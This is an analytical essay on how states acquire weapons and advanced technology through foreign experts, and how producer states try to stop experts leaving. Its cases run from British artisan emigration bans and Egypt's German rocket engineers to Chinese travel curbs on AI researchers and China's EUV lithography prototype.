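From about 1988, German engineers sold Iraq designs and advice for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and Iraqi staff had a test machine running by 1990. Libya employed a foreign engineer on similar work during the 1980s, but it still had no working centrifuge when he left in 1992. Iraq had many more scientists and engineers who could use the advice, which may explain as much of this contrast as how each country managed its foreign experts.

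Hymans seems to recommend less interference and Braut-Hegghammer more oversight, but a ruler can do both by leaving technical decisions to scientists and having other scientists inspect the results. The Huemul project had too much interference and too little oversight. Perón drove out professors for political reasons, then gave Richter almost complete freedom. Hymans, who devotes a chapter to Perón's Argentina, wants autonomy for a scientific profession whose members check each other, whereas Richter had autonomy without these checks.

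### Does foreign help matter?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that did not. His statistical analysis controlled for differences such as industrial capacity and security threats. He defined sensitive nuclear assistance as help with weapons design, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that can produce such material.

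Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change a result like this. Governments may also have chosen to help states that were already determined or likely to succeed. Kroenig's measure covers help from governments and combines materials, plants and advice, so it cannot show the effect of a hired expert alone.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and policy scholar, reviewed the history of gas centrifuges in about twenty countries. He found that most had developed them with little or no direct foreign help, often with small teams, and concluded that export controls cannot stop a reasonably competent state that wants the technology.

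Many of the states that built centrifuges with "little help" still drew on published work by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union had taken from a prisoner-of-war camp and set to work on centrifuges with captured Germans. After his release, he recreated the machine in the United States around 1960. The later builders did not need to hire Zippe because he had already written down part of what he knew. Kemp's evidence also covers only one step in a weapons programme.

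These findings can be reconciled. Suppose foreign help raised a weapons programme's chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent. Most programmes with help would still fail, as Libya's did, and some without it would still succeed. Kroenig could be right that help matters on average, and Kemp could be right that many states can complete a crucial step without it. Poor management could cause a programme to fail with or without foreign help, as Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer argue.

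Kroenig and Kemp still disagree about policy. If help makes a large difference, supplier states can make many weapons programmes fail by refusing it, but if most states can develop the technology alone, refusal mainly delays them. The effect of refusal probably depends on the host state. A country with experienced engineers and competent managers may lose a few years, while one without them may never finish, though it might not have finished with help either.

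## How producer states try to stop experts from leaving

A government can keep a centrifuge plant by refusing to sell it, but it has far less control over an engineer who knows how to build one, since he can leave the country without carrying anything suspicious. Producer states have tried five main ways to keep such people at home, or at least to keep them from teaching foreigners.

| Instrument | What it must do to work | How people get round it |
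|---|---|---|
| Emigration ban | Identify the right people and stop them at the border | Lie about their trade; leave before officials notice them |
| Secrecy and contract law | Make the expert or his new employer fear a court | Move out of the court's reach; take skills and leave the documents |
| Licences for sharing knowledge or services | Make experts ask permission before they teach | Not ask; change citizenship |
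| Threats | Frighten experts more than the pay attracts them | Hire guards; recruit replacements |
| Paid work at home | Reach the few people at risk and pay them for long enough | Take the money and work abroad as well |

Border controls that miss some experts can still be useful if the recruiting state needs a team. Suppose twenty gun-founders try to leave a country, and its border guards have a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, so a kingdom that needs one founder will probably get him, but one that needs five has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting them. This assumes that each attempt is independent, which would not be true if a recruiter bribed a customs officer to let several founders through.

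### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

In the late 1710s John Law, a Scottish financier who ran much of France's economic policy, had agents recruiting British watchmakers and ironworkers. Parliament responded with an act of 1718 (1719 by the modern calendar). Anyone who enticed a skilled worker abroad risked a £100 fine and three months in prison. An artisan who failed to come home within six months of a warning from a British diplomat lost his property and his rights as a subject. Many of Law's recruits returned.

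The French soon tried again through John Holker, a Catholic exile from near Manchester. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he spent decades collecting samples and enticing English workmen for the French government. Parliament kept adding to the law, and *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists acts covering textiles from 1749 to 1786, the metal trades in 1785 and 1786, and coal miners in 1799. The 1786 act also banned the export of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

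Customs officers had to tell skilled spinners from farmhands but often could not. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, sailed for America in 1789, reportedly dressed as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already had locally built copies of these machines, but they did not work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton. American agents also sought out skilled workers. One, Thomas Digges, had a thousand copies of Alexander Hamilton's report on American manufactures printed in Dublin in 1792 to attract artisans.

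Officials could make emigrants swear to their occupation, but the oath worked only if emigrants told the truth. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got away without taking a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem saying, in effect, that whoever imposes an oath is to blame for it. The officers laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few documented cases of perjury like this, though people who lied successfully had little reason to record it.

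Smugglers also took machines abroad, although these were bulkier than people. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, recounts that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance. Insurers presumably did not expect customs to seize most of the machinery.

Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* reports that many British industrialists objected to the policy, partly because it shrank their market and partly because it would push other countries to develop their own machinery. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. For those nineteen years, an engineer could legally go to France and build a machine there that he would have needed a licence to export from Britain. Jeremy concluded that the policy grew steadily more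 contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

The political scientist Peter Andreas, quoted in Hungarian Conservative, judged that the prohibitions slowed the outflow without stopping it. It is hard to say by how many years. Arkwright's first water-powered mill opened in 1771, a German imitation near Düsseldorf in about 1784 and Slater's American mill in 1790, so the law could have delayed the Germans by at most about thirteen years and the Americans by at most nineteen. The true delay must have been shorter, because the Americans spent several of those years at war and had a small market. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found that markets, technical constraints and efforts to encourage or prevent the transfer all shaped its timing in the Philadelphia region.

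The law also mattered less once the Americans had their own machinists. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1810–12, memorised what he could of their power looms, and had one working in Massachusetts within about three years of his return. The economic historian David Landes estimated that perhaps two thousand skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

### Threats and job offers: Egypt's rocket engineers

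In July 1962 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced successful tests of missiles that could strike anywhere in Israel. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, the announcement surprised the Israelis, who then learned that Nasser had recruited German veterans of the wartime V-weapons. The best known were Eugen Sänger, who headed a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, and his colleague Wolfgang Pilz. Daily Alert, a news digest, reports that the two men offered their services to Egypt in 1959, but Sänger said the Egyptians had invited him in 1960 to build a rocket for weather research.

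Israel could not forbid Germans to travel, so its intelligence service, the Mossad, tried to frighten them. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, whose Munich company bought parts for Egypt's rocket programme, disappeared. That November a parcel bomb maimed Pilz's secretary and another killed five Egyptians at the rocket factory. Early in 1963 a gunman in Germany shot at Hans Kleinwächter, a guidance specialist, and missed. Swiss police then arrested an Israeli agent and an Austrian, Otto Joklik, for threatening the daughter of another engineer, Paul Goercke. Joklik had worked on the programme before changing sides, and had claimed that the missiles would carry radioactive waste. A Swiss court convicted both men, and the scandal helped end the career of the Mossad's director, Isser Harel. Some Israeli intelligence officers thought Harel had greatly exaggerated the danger.

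West Germany had better means of persuasion but was slow to use them. In October 1961 its government asked Sänger and his team to come home. He did, but most of his colleagues stayed, he said in an interview reported in *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt* by JTA, a Jewish news agency that followed the affair closely. Politicians in Bonn discussed a law against such work but never passed one. Heinrich Gronau, who had directed a jet fighter programme in Egypt, claimed that Bonn approved of the aircraft work and urged technicians to stay, according to JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program*. His claim goes further than *Agenten Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle* (2016), a research article that describes both West German and Austrian policy as passive.

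Around the end of 1964, Germans working in Egypt were getting offers of better-paid work at home, but at first this barely changed how many Germans worked there. About 125 of the 500 had planned to leave for such work when their contracts expired, but JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* relayed reports that more than 120 others had arrived since early December, leaving Egypt with more Germans than before. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt, 500 Still at Work There* reported that those who remained denied anyone had left for higher pay and boasted of two German applicants for every vacancy.

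These totals mixed aircraft mechanics with rocket designers. Sänger thought that only three highly skilled German space scientists were left in Egypt, with about a dozen others of lower standing, so a few departures could cripple the rocket programme while the total stayed near 500. That seems to have happened in 1965. According to JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts, Seeks to Replace Them*, Pilz refused to renew his contract and left, and a lawyer for the Germans' leader confirmed that no German still held a senior post in missile development. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo, Worked on Rockets* counted at least 80 departures in five months. It attributed them to Egypt's lack of hard currency for salaries, financial inducements from the West German government and industry, and low morale as Bonn and Cairo quarrelled over West German relations with Israel. It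 did not list fear of the Mossad, although engineers might not have admitted this to reporters.

The missiles had serious problems before the engineers left. *The missile development program in the UAR Egypt*, an enthusiast's technical history by Brügge, traces the designs to early French rockets and wartime German ones, including the V-2. Daily Alert reports a plan for 900 missiles whose guidance systems the Germans still had to develop. Missiles that cannot steer are of little military use. The Mossad also threatened some of the men working on guidance, so the effects of the threats cannot be cleanly separated from those of the technical problems.

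The Israeli campaign concentrated on the rockets, so the fighter programme at Helwan offers a rough comparison. The fighter flew in 1964, but Egypt gave it up in 1969, short of money and without a finished engine. The rocket programme would probably have failed even without the threats to its staff, though it might have lasted longer. The job offers look more effective than the bombs, because the clearest series of departures came when West German pay rose and Egypt struggled to match it.

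### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left tens of thousands of weapons scientists with tiny or unpaid salaries. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped several dozen missile specialists and their families at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. That November the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994.

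Scientists and their institutes proposed civilian research projects to the ISTC. If one of the foreign governments agreed to pay for a project, the centre sent tax-free grants directly to the scientists so that their institutes could not keep the money. Its staff could also inspect the work. By its own count, the centre funded about 2,700 projects worth over $800 million while it was based in Moscow and engaged more than 70,000 people. That comes to less than $12,000 per person over two decades, including equipment. Russia announced its withdrawal in 2010 and left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

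The number of people paid is a poor measure of success, because most of them would never have gone to North Korea anyway. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This is encouraging, but the better-connected scientists who won grants may already have been less tempted, and many who say they would consider going might never go.

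The programmes also struggled to reach weapons scientists. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed projects in a similar Department of Energy scheme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. ISTC grants usually funded part-time work, so recipients could still work on weapons for the rest of the week. Some expertise still reached other countries. Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives specialist from a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, worked in Iran from about 1996. Western officials suspected that he had helped with research on nuclear detonators, but he said he had worked only on making tiny diamonds.

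Nobody has shown that a large group of Soviet weapons scientists emigrated to a hostile state. The ISTC helped keep scientists from leaving, but so did Russian border controls and the scientists' attachment to home.

### Licences to teach, and bans on serving

The deemed export rule controls what foreigners learn while they work in the United States. If an American firm shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, so the firm may need a licence first. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees with protected status. It also exempts published information and basic research intended for publication.

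A deemed export rule has to act before an engineer learns a controlled process, because it can't remove what he already knows. He also needs a licence if he later teaches controlled technology abroad, but officials may never hear about it. In 2002 the GAO reported that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed export applications in the previous fiscal year and rejected three. It also found that the department did not properly check whether firms complied with their licence conditions. The low refusal rate is weaker evidence of lax control, since firms may not apply for people they expect the department to refuse.

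In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before helping to develop or produce chips at Chinese plants that made the most advanced types. They now needed a licence even if their help involved no controlled technology. Within days, American makers of chip-making machines pulled engineers out of Chinese plants, and ASML, a Dutch maker, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A 2023 revision exempted Americans employed by companies based in the United States or many allied countries.

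This service ban had an immediate effect because the people it covered had careers and families in America and employers who wanted to obey the law. It is weaker against people willing to change citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the rule appeared, but by 2025 the company listed him as Chinese. The ban also does not apply to foreigners outside the United States, such as the former ASML engineers who have gone to work in China.

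Experts can also cause problems for producer states by working for friendly governments. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former US intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of militants, rival governments, journalists and human rights activists. The Americans first worked through CyberPoint, a Maryland company with a State Department licence. In 2016 the Emirati government moved the project to a local company, DarkMatter, and some of the Americans moved with it for more money. They then helped run Karma, a tool that could break into an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

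American law treats help with military technology as a "defense service", which needs a licence even if the expert exports no equipment. In September 2021 three of the men, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, admitted the facts behind charges of breaking this law and hacking computers. They agreed to pay $1.685 million between them, accept limits on future work and never again hold a US security clearance. In return, prosecutors deferred the case and agreed to drop it after three years if the men complied.

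The penalty came years after the Emirates had obtained the skills, so at most it deterred others. In 2022 Congress barred many former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments on intelligence and similar matters for 30 months after leaving their posts, unless they obtain a waiver. It later made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia.

Companies can also sue. Brazil (2025), in *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had lured 100 employees from Taiwan's TSMC by 2003. TSMC sued twice for theft of trade secrets and won settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but SMIC kept its staff and is now making AI chips with Huawei. Court rulings can also come too late. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, joined Samsung in 2011, but Taiwan's supreme court did not bar him from working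 there until 2015, and then only until the end of that year. He joined SMIC in 2017.

### AI researchers in late 2026

China now has both a published law on exit bans and, according to press reports, a separate system of travel approvals for AI specialists.

Article 4 of China's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026) allows ministries to stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. They must normally give him written reasons and tell him how to appeal, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Other bans in the article last between six months and three years, but National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the technology ban has no stated duration and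 that the government has issued no implementing rules.

Chinese lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) read the order narrowly, stressing in *841 号令深度解读* that it creates no general requirement to ask permission to leave. The immigration authority likewise told the state newspaper Global Times that ordinary travellers have nothing to worry about (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that Chinese officials define national security very broadly, so people could face a ban on leaving without even the basic protections in the order.

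The reported travel approvals go further because they apply even without a breach. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, cites unnamed people who said that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a second Bloomberg story from late September 2026, cites unnamed sources who said that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval even for short trips. The responsible ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions about either report.

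Concern about losing technology grew after the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for about $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, argues that a new State Council order on exit and entry gives such bans a clear legal basis.

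China can enforce these limits much better than Britain could enforce its artisan laws. Leading AI researchers publish under their own names and hold passports, so officials can identify them. Controlling family travel also gives researchers who are allowed abroad a strong reason to return. However, the limits don't affect Chinese researchers who already work elsewhere, and according to Bloomberg, ambitious engineers may now leave earlier in their careers, before the state considers them important.

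American limits on AI researchers are more piecemeal. Sanctions bar Americans from working for the governments of Iran or North Korea, the defence-service rules cover help with weapons, and the 2022 law covers former intelligence staff. The deemed export rule applies to AI work only when that work involves controlled technology. None of these would usually cover an American who trains a general-purpose language model for a friendly government. Washington's newest controls, like the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, restrict technology rather than people. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and requires firms in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to apply for export licences.

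Some American proposals would restrict people directly. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed wider limits on Americans' support for military, intelligence and security bodies in certain foreign countries. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go much further by banning Americans from helping to develop AI in China.

For most AI researchers, the closest restraint is an employment contract. California, home to most American frontier laboratories, enforces almost no noncompete agreements. Britain enforces more of them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some of its British staff not to work for rivals for up to a year. Trade secret law still applies in California. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while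 secretly working with Chinese firms. Investigators can show a jury evidence that files were copied, but they have no such evidence against a researcher who only remembers which experiments failed.

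## Complexity: when latecomers can catch up and when they cannot

A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer from repeating them. The value of this knowledge depends on what the employer wants to build. A cannon founder could bring a new employer most of the skill needed to cast the guns, but a single engineer knows only a small part of how to build a jet fighter.

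### Two claims about latecomers

Alexander Gerschenkron, a Russian-born economic historian at Harvard, gave the classic account of why starting late can help in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, an essay of 1952. He was writing about how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain, and students of international politics later applied his idea to weapons. In that form, the argument runs as follows:

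1. The leading producer pays for all the experiments, including the ones that fail.
2. A latecomer can see which experiments worked, and get the results by buying machines, hiring people or copying.
3. It can find substitutes for what it lacks. In Gerschenkron's examples, large banks in Germany and the state in Russia supplied capital that British industrialists had raised in other ways.
4. The latecomer therefore gets to the same point faster and more cheaply, and can spend what it saves on improvements.

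Gerschenkron didn't think latecomers caught up automatically. China-US Focus, which applies his argument to Chinese weapons, also treats backwardness as an opportunity that a country can waste.

Two political scientists, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, think the argument was sound in 1900 but has since lost much of its force. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, reason as follows:

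1. Copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier can easily build up the skills and facilities it needs, and if the leader's knowledge travels easily.
2. Weapons have become vastly more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s.
3. More components can interfere with each other in more ways, and advanced components leave less room for error. A copier therefore has to master more disciplines and use equipment that civilian industry does not have.
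4. Much of the knowledge of how to make everything work together is tacit and spread across large organisations, so neither a stolen drawing nor a defector carries much of it.
5. Latecomers therefore have to repeat much of the leader's trial and error, and they save little.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Among n components, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might interfere with each other, so ten components make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. This is slower than the "exponential" rate the Gillis describe. The count also greatly overstates the engineers' problem, because they divide an aircraft into modules so that most parts never affect each other. But even a tiny fraction of 45 billion pairs is more than one team can check.

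Small errors also add up. If a machine needs all its parts to work, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, a machine with 100 parts works about 90 per cent of the time and one with 1,000 parts about 37 per cent. The Gillis cite an American stealth aircraft, built to be hard to see on radar, whose stealth was spoiled by three screws that stood less than an eighth of an inch above its surface.

Spies told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought better machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, with Norwegian controls, in breach of Western export rules. A latecomer may therefore be able to make a complex product if somebody will sell it the difficult parts or the machines to make them.

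### Germany's answer to the Dreadnought

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with steam turbines, uniformly large guns and the firepower of two or three older ships. Germany seemed badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had been building battleships for little more than a decade. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the German naval build-up, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support. His navy ignored intelligence about the new design and obstructed German research on turbines.

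The Gillis estimate that Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Krupp's six-inch armour plate was about as good as eight-inch plate from a British manufacturer. The German navy tested its new aiming equipment against a British set and found that the two performed about equally well. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

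The hit rates are only a rough guide, since tactics and visibility also affected them. Germany was a latecomer only in battleships. Its steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world, and the Gillis themselves credit these industries with much of Germany's success.

Japan caught up quickly in warships before the First World War but had less success with fighter aircraft at the end of the century. In 1905 most of its warships were British-made, but by 1912–13 it had two that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. The Gillis call this a policy of copying and improving. The policy also relied on imported expertise. The British firm Vickers designed the Kongō class of those years and built the first ship in England while Japanese engineers studied the work. By the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in much of high technology and had worked with American arms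 makers for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

### China and the F-22

The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, about twenty years after the project began. China started work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, with far more access to foreign knowledge than Germany had. Between 2007 and 2011, hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited former employees of Western aerospace companies and obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble an older fighter, the Su-27.

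The J-20 entered service in 2017, so China took about as long as the United States. The Gillis judged it clearly inferior to the F-22. It was easier to detect from the side and rear, and Chinese media reported problems with its flight control software. Its engines were its worst weakness. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the fighter had to use older, weaker engines.

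The Gillis put China's cost saving at only 14 to 20 per cent per aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. The price of one aircraft is also a poor test of Gerschenkron's argument, because in that argument most of the saving should come from research.

Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment, which estimated that stolen Western technology saved Soviet weapons projects up to two years if they were well advanced and up to five if they were at an early stage. Saving five years on a fighter that takes twenty to develop would be useful, but the copier would still have most of the work to do.

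### What the comparison leaves out

Robert Farley, a political scientist, criticised the choice of cases in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019). The Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth needed cutting-edge research, so Germany may have had an easier task than China. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain did. Farley suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern match for the Dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth.

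The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and that several of its main components were new. They added that the F-22 could also count as a rearrangement, since it improved on existing stealth, engines and sensors. This is a fair answer to the question of how to label each innovation.

Farley's point that the comparison leaves out legal barriers is harder to answer. One British company set up a turbine factory in Germany and another sold the German navy a rangefinder, whereas the United States has never exported the F-22 and Western governments restrict military sales to China. The two cases therefore cannot show how much of China's delay was due to complexity and how much to these restrictions.

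Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, gives foreign help more credit than the Gillis do. After the Soviet Union collapsed, China gained access to former Soviet arms factories, scientists and engineers. Cheung thinks this may have advanced parts of the Chinese arms industry, including fighter aircraft, by a generation or more. But he also sees precision manufacturing as a major bottleneck, which is consistent with the trouble with the engines.

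The J-20 has changed a great deal since the Gillis wrote. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reports that in 2026 China was building a new version with a Chinese engine, the WS-15. It puts the engine's thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F-22's. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc sở hữu tiêm kích tàng hình J-20* estimates that China has 500 to 600 J-20s and makes 100 to 120 a year, whereas the United States stopped after fewer than 200 F-22s. The Lowy Institute's *A red banner year for the PLA* shows that China also has a second stealth fighter, the J-35, which operates from its newest aircraft carrier.

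These figures are outsiders' estimates in admiring press articles. Thrust also does not measure reliability. An earlier Chinese engine reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flying hours, while its Russian counterpart ran for four hundred. Outsiders cannot measure the aircraft's stealth or software either. Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China’s peer stealth threat*, doubts that the aircraft matches American fighters.

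The Gillis were right that China could not take a shortcut. Despite all the stolen data, its new engine reached production about twenty years after the F-22 entered service. But they wrote that they were not predicting failure, and China has reached independent design on the four-level scale. People now argue about whether it is keeping pace with the leading producer.

### The Shahed drone in Russia

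Much of the Gillis' argument does not apply to simpler weapons. The Iranian Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that weighs about 200 kilograms, flies to coordinates set before launch and explodes there. Its engine is a copy of a small German two-stroke, and most of its electronics are ordinary commercial parts.

Russia began firing Iranian Shahed drones at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and soon arranged to make them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. The Washington Post described the plan in August 2023, using leaked documents. Russian workers would first reassemble drones from Iran, then make the airframes and fit Iranian engines and electronics, and finally make almost the whole drone. The target was 6,000 drones by September 2025. The plant sent staff to Iranian drone factories for training, and picked some Central Asian workers because they spoke a language close to Persian.

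According to other leaked documents, which hackers published in 2024, Iran first asked for $375,000 a drone and then agreed to about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. The whole deal, including technology and equipment, reportedly came to $1.75 billion. In 2025 CNN cited a Ukrainian estimate that a Russian-made drone then cost about $70,000. It also quoted a Western intelligence official as saying that about 90 per cent of the production stages now took place in Russia.

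| Period | Estimated output |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 2,700 at Alabuga |
| First nine months of 2024 | 5,760 at Alabuga |
| Mid-2025 | About 2,700 a month in all of Russia, plus decoys |
| January 2026 | About 400 a day in all of Russia, of various types |

These estimates come mainly from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to stress the threat. The figures do not all cover the same things, and the last one may include decoys. But Ukraine also sees how many drones arrive, and the attacks have grown enormously.

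Russian engineers went from assembling kits to changing the design in about two years. They switched to a fibreglass airframe, fitted antennas that are harder to jam and offered a warhead of about 90 kilograms instead of 50. Later versions carried cameras and radio links so that an operator could steer them, and one had a jet engine, although Iran had already shown a jet model of its own.

The Shahed suited this kind of transfer because even a badly made one is useful. If one in ten crashes on the way, the attacker loses no crew and can launch more. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that the assembly workers included students from a local vocational college and around 200 young women from African countries. Building stealth fighters would require a more skilled workforce.

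Russia had a large aerospace industry, so a poorer host would probably have been slower to improve the design. Russia also needed a willing teacher and still depended on foreign parts. In 2024 Reuters reported that another Russian factory was making a similar drone with Chinese engines. The Gillis expected advanced drones to become almost as costly and complex as crewed aircraft. Some may, but the Shahed became cheaper as output rose.

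### A machine that prints chips

The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are a harder test than drones or fighters. A chip-maker covers a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the circuit onto it. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while the best machines of the previous kind use 193-nanometre light.

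EUV light is difficult to produce and control. An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius and makes it glow. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, says that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. The machines weigh 180 tons and cost around $250 million. Only ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

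Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, who worked under false names. China's wider drive to recruit chip specialists from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About a hundred recent graduates took apart components of ASML machines and put them back together while a camera filmed each desk, and received bonuses if they succeeded. Two people who knew the project said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

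The prototype reportedly generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by December 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor because the team, unable to make it as compact as ASML's, enlarged it to get more power. Its main weakness is its mirrors and other optical parts, because China cannot get equivalents of Zeiss's. The team has relied partly on second-hand ASML components and restricted parts from Japan's Nikon and Canon.

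China's government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, but a first working chip is a much easier goal than commercial production. A closer comparison is the test chip that the chip-makers AMD and IBM announced in 2008, seven years after ASML's prototype, with one layer printed on an ASML EUV machine. If China succeeds by 2030, it will have taken five years over a similar step, with a finished machine to imitate.

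This account depends on unnamed sources, and neither the Chinese government nor Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, answered Reuters' questions. A mid-2026 report carried by Euronext still referred to the December account of a prototype, and China remained barred from buying ASML's EUV machines. No public evidence yet confirms that the Chinese machine can print chips.

The ASML veterans seem to have been necessary but far from sufficient. According to Reuters, the wider effort involves thousands of engineers in a network of companies and institutes. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of two teams developing light sources in parallel. Few host states could support work on that scale.

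### When a small group is enough

The cases suggest a rule. A small group of experts, say fewer than a hundred, can bring a state with ordinary factories to repeated production within about five years if four conditions hold:

- **Number of parts:** few enough parts affect each other that the group can understand the whole product between them.
- **Tolerance for error:** a copy that is clearly worse than the original is still worth using.
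- **Suppliers:** the host can make the hardest parts itself, or buy them from several sellers.
- **Speed of change:** the design stays useful for longer than local staff need to learn it.

| Technology | Parts that affect each other | Is a poor copy useful? | Hardest parts | Pace of change | Is a small group enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze cannon | Very few | Often | Metal from many sellers | Decades | Yes |
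| Shahed drone | Few | Yes | Mostly commercial goods | Fast, but mainly in add-on electronics | Yes, for the basic model |
| Dreadnought | Many | Partly | Made in Germany or bought abroad | A few years | No, but a strong industry could catch up |
| Stealth fighter | Very many | Partly | Few makers of engines | Decades, with constant upgrades | No |
| EUV machine | Very many | Hardly, for making chips commercially | One maker of the best mirrors | Slow, but the leader keeps improving | No |

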